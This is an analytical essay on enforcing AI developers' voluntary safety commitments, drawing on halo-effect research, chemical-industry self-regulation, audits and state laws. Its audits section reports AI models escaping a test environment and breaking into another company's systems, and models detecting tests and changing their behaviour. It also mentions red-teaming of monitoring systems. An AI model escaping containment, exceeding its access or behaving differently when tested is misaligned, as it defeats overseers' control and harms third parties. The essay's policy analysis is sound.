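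In the earlier example of 100 imaginary developers, someone who knew the true shares gave a developer with a top model a 45% chance of keeping its commitments, while someone who exaggerated the link between capability and conduct gave it 61%. Suppose both now learn that the developer broke a promise, and that a breach is nine times as likely from a developer that doesn't generally keep its commitments as from one that does. By Bayes' rule, the accurate person's belief falls 37 points, from 45% to 8%, and the other person's falls 46 points, from 61% to 15%. If the value of trust is proportional to belief, the illusory halo increases the developer's loss from breaking the promise by about a quarter.

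This reverses only when trust is very high. The fall is largest for someone who starts at 75%. Above that it shrinks, but it remains at least 37 points until starting trust reaches about 92%. Few Americans seem to trust AI companies nearly that much.

The penalty shrinks if admiration changes how people interpret the breach, which would be Nisbett and Wilson's strong halo effect. Suppose the admirer decides there was probably a good reason for the release, and treats the breach as only twice as likely from an unreliable developer as from a reliable one. Belief then falls 17 points, from 61% to 44%, which is less than half the accurate person's fall. So excusing a company's breach endangers voluntary commitments more than trusting the company too much beforehand.

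### What happens to admired companies that fail

Several studies suggest that a good reputation reduces blame. Smith and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Klein and Dawar, who found that a reputation for social responsibility might reduce the damage a harmful product does to a brand, at least among consumers who care about responsibility. Han, Davies and Grimes (2020) cite the same study for the idea that people hold such a company less responsible for the crisis. In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan found that after product recalls, the share prices of large American companies held up better if the companies had better ratings for social responsibility. Companies that were exceptional at both doing good and avoiding harm suffered almost no reputational damage.

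These studies have the usual limitation of showing the reverse effect, in which good conduct protects a company whose product fails. An AI developer would need a good product to protect it when its conduct fails. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Insurance* (2024) also predicts that a responsible image helps with ordinary failures but may not help when the failure is itself a matter of social responsibility. A broken safety promise seems closer to the second kind.

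Researchers whose work appears on Social Science Space concluded that a focus on good service does more than social responsibility to make expert customers resist negative information about a company, while social responsibility does more for novices. An excellent chatbot might therefore protect its maker's reputation best among the people who know most about chatbots. But in an experiment by Folkes and Kamins, product quality made no difference to people's attitude towards an unethical firm.

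Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than others. They argue that a defect violates people's expectations more when the maker is known for quality.

This doesn't directly contradict Minor and Morgan, because the two studies looked at different kinds of reputation. A recall is more surprising from a company known for reliable cars than from one known for giving to charity. If the damage comes from violated expectations, a developer known for its caution would suffer extra for breaking a safety promise, but one known for clever chatbots wouldn't.

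Rhee and Haunschild also found a smaller penalty for carmakers that had few equally reputed rivals. This matters for AI because customers who are angry with one leading developer can switch to another while their models are similar. If one developer moved clearly ahead, its customers would have no equally good alternative. Its capability would then protect it from punishment even if everyone understood how it had behaved.

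Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that carmakers with middling reputations did the least to reduce defects, less even than those with weak reputations. This result also fits poorly with the simple model, which implies that companies with poor reputations have the least reason to behave well. The model leaves out the trust a company can gain by improving, which may be worth most to a company with little of it.

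On balance, I can't find good support in this research for the assumption that admiring a product reduces the penalty for misconduct, let alone halves it.

Misplaced trust could raise or lower the value of a voluntary commitment, probably depending on what the company was admired for and whether its customers have an alternative.

### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry has already tried relying on promises that carried no penalty if broken. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten guiding principles and six codes that all members had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices.

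Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. One of its board members called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme worked. The study followed toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm for their line of business.

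That last finding was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' progress, but more confident that it didn't speed it up. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Even without penalties, the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half.

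King and Lenox suggest that membership hid carelessness. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so a careless company could join and enjoy the good name. Industry polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment faces a smaller penalty if the public blames "AI companies" in general. Suppose breaking the commitment saves the developer $50 million but destroys $80 million worth of trust, and the loss is spread evenly over four developers. The one that broke its promise loses only $20 million, so it comes out $30 million ahead. Americans seem to distinguish between AI brands to some extent, since they trust Gemini more than Meta AI, but many have never heard of Anthropic or OpenAI.

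The nuclear industry did better with a similar arrangement. According to work by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox cite, its self-regulation greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but it had the backing of a government regulator. The industry's own body twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

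### Who else can enforce a promise

Groups other than the public can also punish a developer. Staff can resign, investors can sell, business customers can cancel contracts, and governments can stop buying or start regulating. Some are also much better placed than the public to notice a breach. An engineer may know that a safety test never happened, and a bank that buys a model may insist on seeing safety test results.

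In the model, the developer's expected loss from a breach is the sum of p × s × V for each group. Suppose a halo has cut the public's part of that loss to $40 million, and business customers' trust is worth another $100 million. If there is a 60% chance that these customers notice a breach and withdraw 30% of their trust, they add $18 million. The total is then $58 million, which is enough to make the developer keep its promise. So a halo among the general public may do no harm if better-informed people are paying attention.

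This is a good objection, but it assumes that these groups are less prone to the halo effect and want the promise kept, and neither is certain. The executives and analysts who rated companies for Fortune seem to have overrated profitable ones, and professional ethical investors held shares in Enron. Investors and customers may also lose money when a developer holds back a model, which would give them a reason to hope it breaks its promise.

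A powerful customer can even punish a company for sticking to its limits, as the Trump administration did when it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Staff know the most about what happens inside a company, but they may own shares in it and can lose their jobs for speaking out. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it more likely that outsiders hear about a breach, which raises p.

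### Precise wording and lists of changes

A promise depends less on trust if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. Responsible Care required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

AI developers' promises often leave similar leeway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three safety frameworks on outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Evidence that a company had broken such a promise is hard to imagine, so p is close to zero however closely people watch.

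The White House commitments also had a gap in scope. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything the industry had released, so a company could stay just behind the leader and never be bound by the commitments. The version that eight more companies signed in September instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. This is a useful test because a company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour.

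Precise wording achieves little if a company can quietly rewrite it, as developers have often done with their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to include a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. But Zhu points out that neither the law nor the code requires a list of every changed commitment, so a general description can satisfy both.

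Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Splitting an explanation into more separate items seems to help readers identify the changes more than making it longer does. Microsoft published six items for a revision with 21 material changes and failed to fully identify 86% of the changes. OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and failed to fully identify 57%.

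A marked-up copy does better still. In one small revision of Anthropic's framework, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries fully identified only three. (A marked-up copy doesn't say which edits matter, so readers still have to work that out.)

There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The share of changes that developers didn't fully identify was 60% in revisions before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. With only three revisions before and five after, the difference could easily be due to chance.

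### Outside audits

Outside auditors can check things that readers of public documents can't. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

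The investigators at OpenAI couldn't question the model involved or directly access data about the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to give a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators the same sort of access employees have. These promises are also voluntary, so they have the same weakness they are meant to fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on the terms in advance. Under their proposal, evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unflattering findings.

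The later history of Responsible Care is a reason not to expect too much from audits. After King and Lenox criticised the programme, its vice president said it had replaced its codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on chemical accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

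One possible reason is that the auditors had little to enforce. Auditors can certify that a company has a system for reducing waste without requiring it to reduce waste by any particular amount. If that is the reason, an auditor who checks an AI developer against a vague framework may approve it just as easily.

Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can see the conduct, an authority can demand a justification, and it can impose consequences. An audit mainly meets the first requirement, and even that is becoming harder with AI because some models can detect tests and change their behaviour.

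### Legal penalties

A legal penalty doesn't depend on what the public thinks of a chatbot. In the example where a halo cuts the expected loss to $40 million, any expected penalty above $10 million would make the developer keep its promise.

The new state laws may not reach that figure through fines alone. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article on the payments news site The Paypers, describes one of these laws. From January 2027, the law will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue and would raise the expected loss in the example only from $40 million to $41 million.

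The reporting rules could matter more than the fine. If they raised the chance that outsiders notice a breach from 50% to 80%, the expected loss would rise from $40 million to $64 million, and the developer would keep its promise. California's SB 53 works partly this way, by requiring incident reports within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers.

Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, will require large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit of their compliance with the law every year starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law of its kind.

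Consumer protection law can penalize a company whose statements about a voluntary promise deceive people. The October 2026 CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations by both companies. The agency had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas don't establish that either company deceived anyone.

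Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states still have to prove their allegations.

Liability may also lead companies to make vague promises, or none, because they can be sued over precise ones. Zhu's counts don't show this so far. Changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, though this is again based on very few revisions.

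The state lawsuits concern what OpenAI told people about a product they could use, whereas breaking a pledge to hold back a dangerous model could harm people who never used the product or read the pledge. Even if the states win, the same law may still be hard to apply to such a pledge, particularly if the developer openly withdraws it before releasing the model.
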